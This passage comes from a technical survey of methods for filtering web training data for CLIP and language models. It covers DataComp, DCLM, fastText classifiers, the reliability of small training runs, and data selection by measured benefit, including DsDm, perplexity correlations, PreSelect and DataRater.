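which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For LAION-2B, it kept pairs with an English caption and a similarity above 0.28.

Testing whether the resulting data was as good as OpenAI's requires holding the model constant. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, without training them on that task. The table gives compute as a multiple of what OpenAI's model used.

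| Training data | Pairs (billions) | Model | Compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 0.4 | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 75.5 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 73.1 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | ViT-H/14 | 6 | 78.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 | ViT-g/14 | 9 | 78.5 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 | ViT-L/14 | 1 | 79.2 |

The best model trained on LAION's public data outperformed OpenAI's because it used nine times the compute. With the same model and compute, training on LAION's data gave a score 2.4 points lower than training on OpenAI's, despite LAION having almost six times as many pairs.

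DataComp-1B, in the last row, came out of the contest that Gadre and colleagues set up. They collected 12.8 billion image–caption pairs from Common Crawl, removed near-copies of the test images, and fixed the model and training code. Contestants chose which pairs to keep. Because a filter also determines the size of the dataset, Gadre and colleagues let size vary and fixed the number of pairs the model processes in training. At the largest scale that number was 12.8 billion, so training on a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs took two passes. They evaluated each finished model on 38 tests.

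The contest had four scales, each with ten times as much candidate data and training as the one below. Gadre and colleagues ran over 300 baseline experiments. At the largest scale, a model trained on the whole pool reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Filtering with LAION's rule raised this to 75.5%, and keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity under a larger CLIP model raised it to 76.4%. The best baseline also required each image to resemble one in ImageNet's training set, and reached 79.2%.

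That last step partly aims at the test. It added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 to the average over all 38 tests.

Only subsets chosen by score beat the full pool, and they worked best at around 30% of its size. Random subsets of any size never beat it, so the gain came from which pairs remained rather than from having fewer of them. Methods ranked similarly across scales, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, but at the smallest scale the best method from the larger scales was clearly worse than plain similarity filtering (3.9% against 5.1% on ImageNet).

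### Good models that make poor filters

*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better CLIP models are better at filtering data for new CLIP models, in which case the process could be repeated with each new model. It used various CLIP models to filter the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs, trained a new model on each selection, and measured the new model's ImageNet accuracy. The filtering model's own ImageNet accuracy did not correlate with the new model's. One filtering model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP model was as good a filter.

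The data used to train the filter mattered much more. Fang and colleagues took 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a fairly clean set of captioned images, replaced increasing shares of them with unfiltered pairs from the crawl, and trained a filter on each mixture. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell gradually as the share of crawl data rose, but even a small amount of unfiltered data made filtering with them only slightly better than using no filter.

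A likely reason is that recognising objects and filtering data require different abilities. A model trained on mismatched image-caption pairs can still recognise a dog, but it has also learned to accept a photograph of a dog captioned "free shipping", which a filter needs to score low.

Fang and colleagues also tried classifiers of the type used for GPT-3, trained on images without their captions. A model trained on the unfiltered data reached 17.6% on ImageNet. Filtering with classifiers that used Conceptual 12M as the reference raised this to between 20.3% and 21.8%, and using ImageNet itself as the reference raised it to between 24.2% and 26.6%. A CLIP filter trained on Conceptual 12M reached 28.9%. It checks only whether the image and caption agree, without a fixed standard for what a good image looks like.

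The best filter in *Data Filtering Networks* was a small CLIP model trained on 357 million image-text pairs with captions checked by people, then on three benchmark training sets, including ImageNet's. Keeping the top-scoring 15% of DataComp's full pool produced a dataset on which the standard ViT-L/14 scored 81.4% on ImageNet, up from 79.2% for DataComp-1B. The average over the 38 tests rose only from 66.3% to 66.9%. The extra training on the benchmark sets partly explains why ImageNet accuracy rose more than the average. In a smaller trial, that training raised ImageNet accuracy by over five points and the average by one.

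The caption check has no equivalent for text because a web page has no paired content that should match it. Text filters have to rely on a reference set, a grader or some other proxy for quality, and a contest for language models could compare these proxies.

### DataComp for language models

DCLM, built by Li and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the image contest, is a contest for language-model training data. Its pool holds 240 trillion tokens, extracted afresh from the raw HTML of all of Common Crawl up to the end of 2022. Contestants can filter the pool or mix in data from elsewhere, then train a standard transformer with fixed training code.

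There are five scales. Each has its own random share of the pool, about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on.

| Parameters | Tokens trained on | Tokens in the pool | H100-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 8 billion | 0.47 trillion | 26 |
| 1.4 billion | 29 billion | 1.6 trillion | 240 |
| 2.8 billion | 56 billion | 3.2 trillion | 740 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.9 trillion | 3,700 |
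| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 7,300 |

The first four rows follow the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and the last doubles it.

Each finished model takes 53 tests. The main result is the CORE score, an average over 22 of them that Li and colleagues chose because they give a steady signal even for small models. They rescale each test so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100:

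score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

On a test with four options, an accuracy of 55% becomes 100 × (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40. Without this rescaling, a model that knew nothing would score about 50 on a yes-or-no test and about 25 on a four-option test.

Comparing datasets with small models saves compute, but the results are useful only if small models rank datasets as large ones do. Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same datasets and compared their scores with those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The linear correlation was 0.838 for models of 0.4 billion parameters, 0.956 for 1.4 billion and 0.982 for 2.8 billion. Much of their testing used the 1.4-billion-parameter size, which takes about a fifteenth of the compute of the largest model. They ran 416 baseline experiments.

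The first tests compared text extraction methods, with 1.4-billion-parameter models and the same rules applied after extraction. Text from resiliparse gave a CORE score of 24.1, text from trafilatura 24.5, and Common Crawl's ready-made WET files 20.7. Switching from WET files to either extractor raised the score by over three points, more than any quality filter in the tests below added at the same model size.

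Li and colleagues next rebuilt RefinedWeb's rules and added deduplication. This rule-based corpus was the baseline that every quality filter had to beat.

### How fastText scores a page

The filter that won, fastText, is one of the simplest. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, designed it at Facebook for jobs like sorting reviews into positive and negative. It works in four steps:

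1. Split the text into words and, usually, pairs of neighbouring words.
2. Look up a short list of numbers for each word and each pair.
3. Average all the lists into one.
4. Compute a weighted sum of the averaged numbers for each label, and turn the sums into probabilities.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers and the document is "why does ice float". It has four words and three pairs. A trained classifier might hold these values:

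| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| why | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| does | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ice | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| float | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| why does | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| does ice | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ice float | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Let the weights be (2, −1) for the label "high quality" and (−1, 3) for "ordinary crawl". The sums are then 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and −0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = −0.3. The softmax function turns them into a probability:

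e^1.1 / (e^1.1 + e^−0.3) = 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.74) = 0.80.

The page scores 0.80, mostly because of "why does", a pair that is common where people explain things. Shuffling the page into "float ice does why" keeps the words but changes the pairs, and the score drops to 0.61, assuming the new pairs have zeros in both columns. GPT-3's classifier, which counted single words, would have given both versions the same score. But fastText uses word order only between neighbours, so its score cannot reflect whether one sentence follows from another.

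Training starts from random numbers and adjusts the lists and the weights together until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. Joulin and colleagues avoided listing every word pair by using the same slot method as GPT-3's classifier, with 10 million slots.

Joulin and colleagues trained fastText on over a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary CPU. One training pass over a set of Amazon reviews took 10 seconds, while deep neural networks needed hours on a GPU. The best deep network classified 95.7% of those reviews correctly, and fastText classified 94.6% correctly. This speed lets developers score every document in a pool of trillions of tokens without GPUs.

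### Which filter won

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues applied each filter to the rule-based corpus and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the result.

| Filter | CORE score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 |
| Perplexity under an existing language model | 29.0 |
| fastText | 30.2 |

Some more elaborate methods did worse than the rules alone. They included ranking pages by the links between them, removing pages with similar meanings, and classifying pages by their embeddings.

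Ask-LLM, which has a large language model read each page in full, did worse than fastText, which averages word vectors. This casts some doubt on the idea that a more capable model makes a better filter, and it is similar to what Fang and colleagues found for images. However, Ask-LLM can be run with different prompts and grading models, and this comparison tested only one of each. Busa-Fekete and colleagues later changed only the prompt and moved several benchmark scores by a point or two, which is about the gap between Ask-LLM and fastText in the table. Ask-LLM and the perplexity filter are 0.4 points apart, so their order could easily be chance.

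The reference set made a larger difference. Li and colleagues trained fastText classifiers on four kinds of "good" text and compared them by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens of filtered data. They then varied the cut-off for the best classifier. The reference text included OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly written by GPT-4, and ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

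| Reference set | Share of pages kept | CORE score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Approximation of GPT-3's reference set | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

With the same classifier and cut-off, the best reference set beat Wikipedia by 5.3 points. Chatbot answers and forum explanations were much better reference text than Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages, which developers had relied on since 2019. The MMLU column is less informative because most of these models scored barely above chance.

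Part of the advantage may come from the form of the texts, since OpenHermes and ELI5 consist of questions with explanatory answers and many CORE tests are also questions. The DataComp-LM model card describes the released classifier only by how it was built: the high-quality label means OpenHermes and ELI5 text, the other label means web crawl, and the cut-off is a percentile of the scores.

In training runs of 138 billion tokens, keeping 20% of the data instead of 10% lowered the score by 2.3 points. With much more compute, a looser cut can give better results.

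### Mixing and human judgement

Since GPT-3, developers had commonly added books, Wikipedia, code and scientific papers to their web text. Li and colleagues tested this practice by replacing about a third of the training text with such sources, taken from RedPajama, and training 1.4-billion-parameter models. The replacement raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline, the corpus made with the winning classifier. On these tests, curated sources helped when the web text was poor but hurt after strict filtering, when they replaced better text. The CORE tests are mostly about language and common knowledge, so they barely measure what a model learns from code.

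In the other experiment, Li and colleagues asked human readers to judge a few hundred pages, then measured how well each filter's scores agreed with the readers' judgments. Filters that agreed more closely with people did not produce better models. The sample was small and the readers were mostly researchers, but the finding is relevant to every project that tuned its rules by reading samples. It also weakens the reasoning behind LLM graders, whose prompts describe what a person would call a good page.

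### Contamination and the full-size model

Any filter that selects web text resembling exam questions may also select copies of the actual questions. MMLU's questions, for example, are public and appear on web pages. For the image contest, Gadre and colleagues removed near-copies of the test images from the pool beforehand. Li and colleagues did not remove test questions from the text pool, since partial overlaps are hard to define for text, but they supplied tools for finding such overlaps.

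They also tested whether copied test questions explained the filter's gains. They removed pages from their corpus that contained an MMLU question together with one of its answer options, did the same for HellaSwag, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. The scores did not fall, and MMLU was about a point higher than without the removal, which is presumably noise. Copied questions therefore do not explain the gains, though a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and pages that teach exactly what a question asks.

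DCLM-Baseline also outperformed FineWeb-Edu under the same recipe. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained for 276 billion tokens on DCLM-Baseline scored 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU, while the same model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 and 37.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers, because the two datasets also differ in extraction, filtering rules and deduplication.

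For the final test, Li and colleagues trained a DCLM model of about 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored about 64% on MMLU, compared with 57% for MAP-Neo, until then the best model of this size with public training data. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with more than six times as much compute. These comparisons again mix the effect of the data with other differences between the models, but compute cannot explain the DCLM model's lead over MAP-Neo, because the DCLM model used the least of the three.

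The researchers added code and mathematical text to the final model's web corpus, and raised the share of mathematics to 30% near the end of training, to make the model useful for those subjects too. They list weak performance on code and mathematics among the limitations of DCLM-Baseline itself. They also changed one design choice at a time, so they could have missed combinations that work well together, and they had too little compute to study how much scores vary between identical runs.

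### How far small runs can be trusted

That last limit affects most tables in this literature. A one-point gap between two filters means little if training the same model twice can produce one that large.

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, among them C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, several versions of Dolma, and DCLM-Baseline filtered with various classifiers and cut-offs. They trained 1,050 models in total, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters for each corpus and three random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and the order of its training text. The training took about 820,000 H100-hours, ten times as many as Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb.

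On most tests, the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their seed was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora, even for the largest models. The CORE score should vary less because it averages many tests, but the half-point differences in several comparisons above are still too small to interpret.

Magnusson and colleagues then measured how often small training runs correctly predict which of two corpora is better. For each of the 300 pairs among 25 corpora, they checked whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. The share of pairs where it did is the decision accuracy, which would be 50% by chance. Models of 150 million parameters reached about 80%, using roughly 2% of the compute of the larger models.

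So about one decision in five was wrong. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.956 that Li and colleagues reported. The correlation is high when the datasets differ a lot, because the poor ones score low at every model size, and it can stay high even if similar datasets change rank. Developers mostly choose between similar datasets, such as those produced by a 10% and a 15% cut. However, decision accuracy counts every wrong choice as a full error, even when the two datasets are nearly equal and the choice matters little.

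How well small models predicted results depended heavily on the benchmark. They predicted results on MMLU and ARC well with very little compute. HellaSwag needed much more compute, and SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, was hard to predict at any model size. A benchmark is predictable if repeated runs give similar scores, or if models trained on different corpora get very different scores.

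Scoring the probability a model assigns to the right answer, instead of whether it picks that answer, often helps. A model too small to write a working program can still assign a higher or lower probability to the correct one. This measure raised small models' decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, but it did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

Developers sometimes train several small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this, and none beat ranking the corpora at one small size with the same compute. This is surprising because a curve can in principle show that one dataset will overtake another, unlike results from a single size. The results cover models up to 1 billion parameters and one training length, 100 tokens per parameter, so it remains untested whether rankings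 at 1 billion parameters hold for models a hundred times larger.

### An objection to the fixed recipe

Comparing filters by training the same model on each dataset assumes that the same training settings are fair to every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They argue that developers tune the settings of a large run to its data, so tests should compare datasets using settings tuned to each one.

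The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, matters more than any other setting. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM's data and on a more strictly deduplicated version, using two similar learning rates that a developer might plausibly choose and three seeds for each run. The original data gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

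They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the loss on the validation text (text held out for measuring progress) changes by about

−ηg + ½η²h,

where g measures how well the direction learned from the training data agrees with the one the validation text calls for, and h measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset A has g = 1 and h = 4, and dataset B has g = 0.8 and h = 1. At η = 0.05, the loss falls by 0.045 with A and 0.039 with B. At η = 0.2, it falls by 0.12 with A and 0.14 with B. The winner changes though the data have not.

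Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a tiny learning rate, where the term with h almost vanishes. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing the small models' ranking of the datasets with that of 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the small models' ranking was often very different. At a rate at least 30 times lower, the rank correlation exceeded 0.95.

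The sketch above does not explain why this works. At the best possible learning rate, the loss falls by g²/2h, which is 0.125 for A and 0.32 for B, so the tiny rate would pick A and a tuned run would pick B. The support for the proposal is the experiment and a proof for a simplified kind of network. One drawback is that only g counts at a tiny rate, and Wang and colleagues describe g as a measure of how similar the training data are to the validation text. Their main measure was loss on text from the Pile, so a developer who adopts the method has to be sure that the validation text resembles the text the model is meant to handle.

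The objection seems to matter most when the datasets differ little. Li and colleagues varied the learning rate and another setting for C4, RedPajama and DCLM-Baseline, and the ranking of the three hardly changed. Gadre and colleagues saw the same for images. Those datasets differ widely, whereas the reversal that Wang and colleagues found was between two versions of the same corpus.

### Marin's tests of the classifier

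Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments, returned to the question of whether fastText is the best classifier or only the one that needs the least compute. *Fasttext vs BERT* (2025) compares fastText, using word pairs as features, with BERT, which relates all the words of a passage to one another. Marin trained both classifiers with MMLU questions as the reference set and the same negative examples from DCLM's pool. It then scored FineWeb pages with each classifier, kept the top 10% or 20%, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the pages it kept.

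BERT did best when it kept the top 20% of the data. On Paloma, a collection of held-out text from many sources, the model trained on BERT's selection beat the one trained on fastText's by about 0.015 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is a perplexity about 4% lower. Keeping only the top 10% gave worse results, which the researchers attributed to a pool too small for so strict a filter. They saw no reason to keep using fastText if a developer has the resources to run BERT over a whole crawl.

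Li and colleagues had found the opposite when they tried a neural classifier on page embeddings. This may be because they kept the embedding model fixed and trained only the last step to recognise good pages, whereas Marin's researchers trained all of BERT. The two groups also measured results differently. Marin's researchers used loss, while Li and colleagues used a set of downstream tests.

An earlier Marin experiment suggests that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Quality Classifier Comparison* keeps fastText and the 20% cut but varies the reference set. Judged by bits per byte, the best reference was Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, with Wikipedia close behind. In Li and colleagues' tests, Wikipedia had been more than five points worse than OpenHermes and ELI5. Both projects found ELI5 valuable, and adding more of it helped Marin's models more than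 adding OpenHermes did.

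## 2024–2026: filters trained on measured benefit

The fixed-recipe tests judged filters by the performance of models trained on the data they selected, but the filters were still based on someone's idea of good text, such as Li and colleagues' reference set of OpenHermes and ELI5. From 2024, several groups instead estimated how much training on a page would lower a model's error on chosen tasks, and built their filters from those estimates.

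### The problem in its exact form

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, state the goal as an optimisation problem. Take a pool of pages and a budget that allows training on k of them. Let S be any set of k pages from the pool. The target loss of S is

L(S) = the average of ℓ(x; M(S)) over the examples x of the target tasks,

where M(S) is the model that results from training on S, and ℓ is that model's loss on x. The best selection is the set S with the lowest L(S). The formula contains no notion of quality. If a page of gibberish lowers the loss on the target tasks, it belongs in the selection.

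The only certain way to find L(S) is to train a model on S, and there are far too many sets to try. A pool of 100 pages has about 17 trillion different sets of 10 pages, and an exact solution would take one training run for each. Engstrom and colleagues used C4 as their pool and cut it into 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens.

To make the problem manageable, all the methods in this section score each page, passage or website separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. This ignores that a page's value can depend on the rest of the training data. A tenth explanation of photosynthesis probably teaches a model less than the first, but the other nine do not affect its score.

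### DsDm: estimating the effect of each passage

A datamodel predicts how well a model will do from the list of passages in its training set. DsDm uses the simplest version, in which each passage i has a fixed effect θᵢ on the target loss:

predicted L(S) = the sum of θᵢ over all passages i in S.

A negative θᵢ means that including passage i lowers the predicted loss. Sorting the passages by θ and taking the k lowest therefore gives the k-passage selection with the lowest predicted loss.

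The direct way to estimate the effects is to train models on many random subsets of the pool and fit a regression to their losses, which takes at least thousands of training runs. (Datakit, a later project, uses regression over small training runs to mix web text.) Engstrom and colleagues took a shortcut with an existing method, TRAK:

1. Train four models of 125 million parameters, each on a random 38% of C4.
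2. For every passage in C4, compute the gradient, which describes how training on that passage would change the model's parameters. Compress it to 16,384 numbers.
3. Do the same for the examples of the target tasks.
4. Score each passage by how well its gradient matches those of the target examples, after correcting for directions that are common throughout C4. Passages that the model still predicts badly count for more.

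TRAK approximates a trained network as a logistic regression, because small changes to the network's parameters change its output almost linearly. For logistic regression, statisticians have a formula for the effect of removing one training example.

The first experiment used four target tasks: SQuAD, trivia questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, simple algorithm problems, and LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. For each task, the team selected passages with DsDm and with two methods that look for wording similar to the target's. These were a classifier like GPT-3's and DSIR, which picks text whose word sequences are about as frequent as in the target. The team trained a 125-million-parameter model on each selection.

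DsDm improved the results on all four tasks, matching a larger model trained on random text with ten times the compute. The similarity methods did not consistently beat random selection, even though each used the task's own examples as its reference set. For SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia, DSIR picked passages on the Greek Bible and the Soviet wartime government. DsDm picked an advertisement for leather sofas that contains a question, and a dictionary page that keeps repeating one phrase. Models trained on the passages that DsDm ranked lowest did much worse than models trained on random text.

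### The objection that selection only fits the test

A filter built to raise SQuAD scores should raise them, but developers also want models that do well on tasks the filter did not target. Engstrom and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They selected text for SQuAD, *Jeopardy!* and LAMBADA together, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters, and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. In this experiment, the similarity methods used a typical "high-quality" reference set of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 benchmarks.

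| Selection from C4 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 |
| Removal of passages with similar meanings | 36.4 |
| GPT-3's type of classifier | 35.6 |
| DSIR | 35.2 |
| DsDm | 38.3 |
| Random, with twice the compute (1.8 billion parameters) | 38.3 |

DsDm improved models as much as doubling the training compute, while both similarity methods did slightly worse than random selection. Giving the similarity methods the same three target tasks as DsDm did not help, so DsDm's gain came from how it scores passages as well as from its choice of targets.

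Wettig and colleagues had seen the same with Wikipedia-like text. Still, Li and colleagues' best reference set improved on rule-filtered text, so not every reference set fails.

DsDm's average gain came entirely from reading comprehension, where accuracy rose from 27.1 to 33.0, and world knowledge, where it rose from 29.7 to 34.3. These are the categories most like SQuAD and *Jeopardy!*. On common sense, language understanding and symbolic problems, the averages changed by less than a point, and HellaSwag fell from 44.9 to 42.3. In a separate trial, selecting for LAMBADA alone made models worse at world knowledge than random selection did. The choice of target tasks therefore largely determines what the model gets better at, so a developer who wants a general model needs a varied set.

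The team also checked C4 for copied test questions, counting a question as leaked if a single passage contained both the question and its answer, ignoring capitals and spaces. They removed six leaked questions from the LAMBADA test and found none in the other three target tasks.

In DsDm, training the four small models and computing all the gradients took about 1.2 billion passes, each over 1,024 tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, that is about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, more than four times the compute used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Engstrom and colleagues argue that developers can spread this compute over many training runs on the same data, and that the small models' scores remain useful for larger models.

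That is reasonable for C4, which has about 220 billion tokens, but Li and colleagues' largest run has a pool of 15.7 trillion. Computing gradients for that pool with four such models would take about 4.7 × 10²² operations, over four times as many as the training run itself. Later methods needed a way to score trillions of tokens with less compute.

### Perplexity correlations: using models that already exist

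*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids the expense of training models to select data by using 90 of the hundreds that are free to download. The method measures each model's loss on a website's text and its error on a benchmark, which is possible even if the model's training data is secret. If the models that predict a website's text well also tend to do well on the benchmark, the method treats the website as good training text.

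For each website, it ranks the models by their loss on the site's pages, with rank 1 for the lowest loss. The score is

γ = the sum over pairs of models k and l of sign(y_k − y_l) × (r_k − r_l),

where y is a model's benchmark error and r is its rank. The sign is +1 if model k has the higher error and −1 if it has the lower one. A pair adds to the score when the model that does worse on the benchmark also predicts the text worse.

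This example uses four models and two pages, and treats each page as if it were a whole website. One page explains why ice floats, and the other lists product codes.

| Model | Benchmark error | Loss on the ice page (rank) | Loss on the product codes (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.10 (4) | 2.10 (2) |
| B | 50% | 0.95 (2) | 2.30 (4) |
| C | 40% | 0.97 (3) | 2.05 (1) |
| D | 30% | 0.80 (1) | 2.20 (3) |

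Four models make six pairs. For the pair A and B, A has the higher error, so the ice page gets 4 − 2 = 2. Taking the pairs in the order AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, the scores are

- ice page: 2 + 1 + 3 − 1 + 1 + 2 = 8
- product codes: −2 + 1 − 1 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 0

The highest possible score is 10, for a page whose losses rank the models exactly as the benchmark does. (The formula counts every pair twice, which only doubles the scores.) The ice page scores close to that, while the losses on the product codes are unrelated to how good the models are. Only the order of the losses matters, so a difficult text can score high if better models have lower losses on it.

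This correlation does not prove that training on pages that good models predict well improves a model. Thrush and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a connection. They assume that a model's benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of its losses on different websites. If none of the weights is negative, a developer can sample each website in proportion to its weight. The training loss is then that weighted sum, so lowering it also lowers benchmark error. In practice, they selected whole websites in descending order of score until they had enough tokens. They then trained a fastText classifier to distinguish pages on the selected sites from other pages, and used it to filter the pool page by page.

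They measured losses on 9,841 websites and trained models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion selected tokens. Four of the eight tests were in English, and four were translations of LAMBADA into German, French, Spanish and Italian. Their method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven approaches. Li and colleagues' classifier averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter, but 1.375 when the team replaced that filter with one for each test's language. So on these tests their method nearly matched the best hand-built filter without anyone having to choose a reference set or a language.

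Because the team knew that many selection methods look good in their first paper and fail later, they used the first public version of their paper to announce larger experiments on Li and colleagues' data before training any models on it. This committed them to reporting bad results too. The target was the average of the 22 CORE tests, and the models had up to 1.4 billion parameters.

When the classifier filtered the raw pool, it beat Li and colleagues' classifier, and its lead grew with model size. It gave no benefit on text that had already passed through rules and deduplication. This may be because the remaining sites had similar scores. Rescaled as correlations, the scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 across the raw pool but only from 0.23 to 0.33 across the filtered one. This limits the method's practical value for developers who already use rules and deduplication.

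The team announced their experiments in advance, which makes this result more trustworthy than most in the field. Their one departure from the plan was to use their own training and testing code, because they could not easily run Li and colleagues' code. Their scores are therefore not comparable with the CORE scores in other papers.

The correlations also appear to be crude. A model's plain average loss over all websites predicted its rank on ARC's easier science questions almost as well as the weighted losses did, explaining 86% of the variation against 89%. Good models predict nearly all text better, and the method depends on the small differences that remain. The ten sites that correlated most strongly with performance on these questions included two children's hospitals and an animal hospital.

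### PreSelect: one family of models, one page at a time

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, started from the same idea but scored single pages. Their method, PreSelect, computes

score = (pairs in which the model with the better benchmark score has the lower loss) / (all pairs).

In the example above, the ice page ranks five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.83. The product codes rank three correctly and score 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

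They also used fewer models: six, all from Meta's first two Llama generations, with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. When they tried models from different families, the selected text was no better than a random selection. They blamed noise in the benchmark scores, since a prompt that suits one family may not suit another. But benchmark scores within a family depend heavily on model size, so a page's high score may mostly mean that the page is easier for a bigger Llama than for a smaller one.

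PreSelect scored 900,000 pages, 300 from each of the 3,000 most common websites in the pool. It trained a fastText classifier on the 200,000 best-scoring and 200,000 worst-scoring pages. It then trained 1-billion-parameter models on each method's top 10% of a rule-filtered pool, or 30 billion tokens. The table gives the models' average accuracy on seven tasks and their loss on program code in bits per character (lower is better).

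| Selection | Average accuracy | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.1 | 0.901 |
| Lowest perplexity | 29.1 | 0.853 |
| Perplexity correlations, page by page | 29.3 | 0.833 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 31.1 | 0.816 |
| DCLM's classifier | 31.2 | 0.773 |
| PreSelect | 33.4 | 0.744 |
| Random, 300 billion tokens | 31.3 | 0.804 |

In the last row, a model trained on the tenth of the pool that PreSelect chose did better than one trained on ten times as much unselected text. For 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, PreSelect scored 39.5, DCLM's classifier 37.8 and random selection 34.7.

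The seven tasks somewhat overstate the method's advantage. At 1 billion parameters, it leads random selection by 5.3 points on those tasks but by 3.1 points over 15 benchmarks. One of the seven is MMLU, on which all these models scored about 26%, close to guessing.

Shum and colleagues also tested the method on C4 with a different model design, using published figures for the other methods. The 1-billion-parameter models scored 44.7 with random selection, 44.6 with DSIR, 45.2 with DsDm and 46.8 with PreSelect. The DSIR result supports Engstrom and colleagues' finding that selecting by similarity may not improve on random selection, but DsDm's advantage over random selection is only half a point here.

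PreSelect uses benchmarks only to rank the six models, so the classifier never trains on benchmark questions. The lower loss on code is also some evidence that the method does more than fit the benchmarks, because that loss measures how well the models predict ordinary program files.

The classifier's selections were odd in some ways. Wikipedia made up 3.1% of the selected text, compared with 0.4% of a random sample. Fan fiction and erotic stories also became more common, and sites hosting them were four of the top eight sources. The words that most lowered a page's score included "COVID-19", "coronavirus" and "2020". A model trained on this selection would probably be worse at answering questions about the pandemic, but its scores on standard benchmarks would barely change as a result.

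### DataRater: learning scores during training

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, avoided benchmarks altogether. The target was loss on held-out text from the same corpus, so the method selects the pages that help a model learn the whole corpus faster. The scorer is a small transformer of 50 million parameters, and it learns by trial and error alongside several language models:

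1. Take a batch of pages and have the scorer rate each one.
2. Turn the ratings into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function.
3. Train a 400-million-parameter model on the weighted batch for two steps.
4. Measure the model's loss on held-out text.
5. Work backwards through the two training steps to find how a change in each rating would have changed that loss, and adjust the scorer accordingly.

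Step 5 produces a meta-gradient, a gradient taken through the training process. Suppose a batch has two pages, each with a weight of 0.5. A full step on page A alone would lower the held-out loss by 0.02, and a full step on page B alone would raise it by 0.01. For small steps, the effects roughly add, so the weighted step lowers the loss by 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would lower the loss by 0.008. The scorer therefore learns to rate pages like A higher and pages like B lower.

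Calian and colleagues repeated this with eight language models at once and restarted them from time to time, so that the scorer was trained with models at different stages of training. They then used the finished scorer as an ordinary filter that drops the lowest-rated pages.

In one study, researchers trained a separate scorer for each of three corpora and chose how much to discard by testing five settings with a 50-million-parameter model. Discarding 75% worked best for the Pile, 50% for a less cleaned version of C4, and 10% for C4 itself. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons across model sizes and measures. In the best case, a 1-billion-parameter model reached the unfiltered model's final score with 46.6% less compute, including the compute used for filtering. On C4, the gains were small and some benchmark scores fell.

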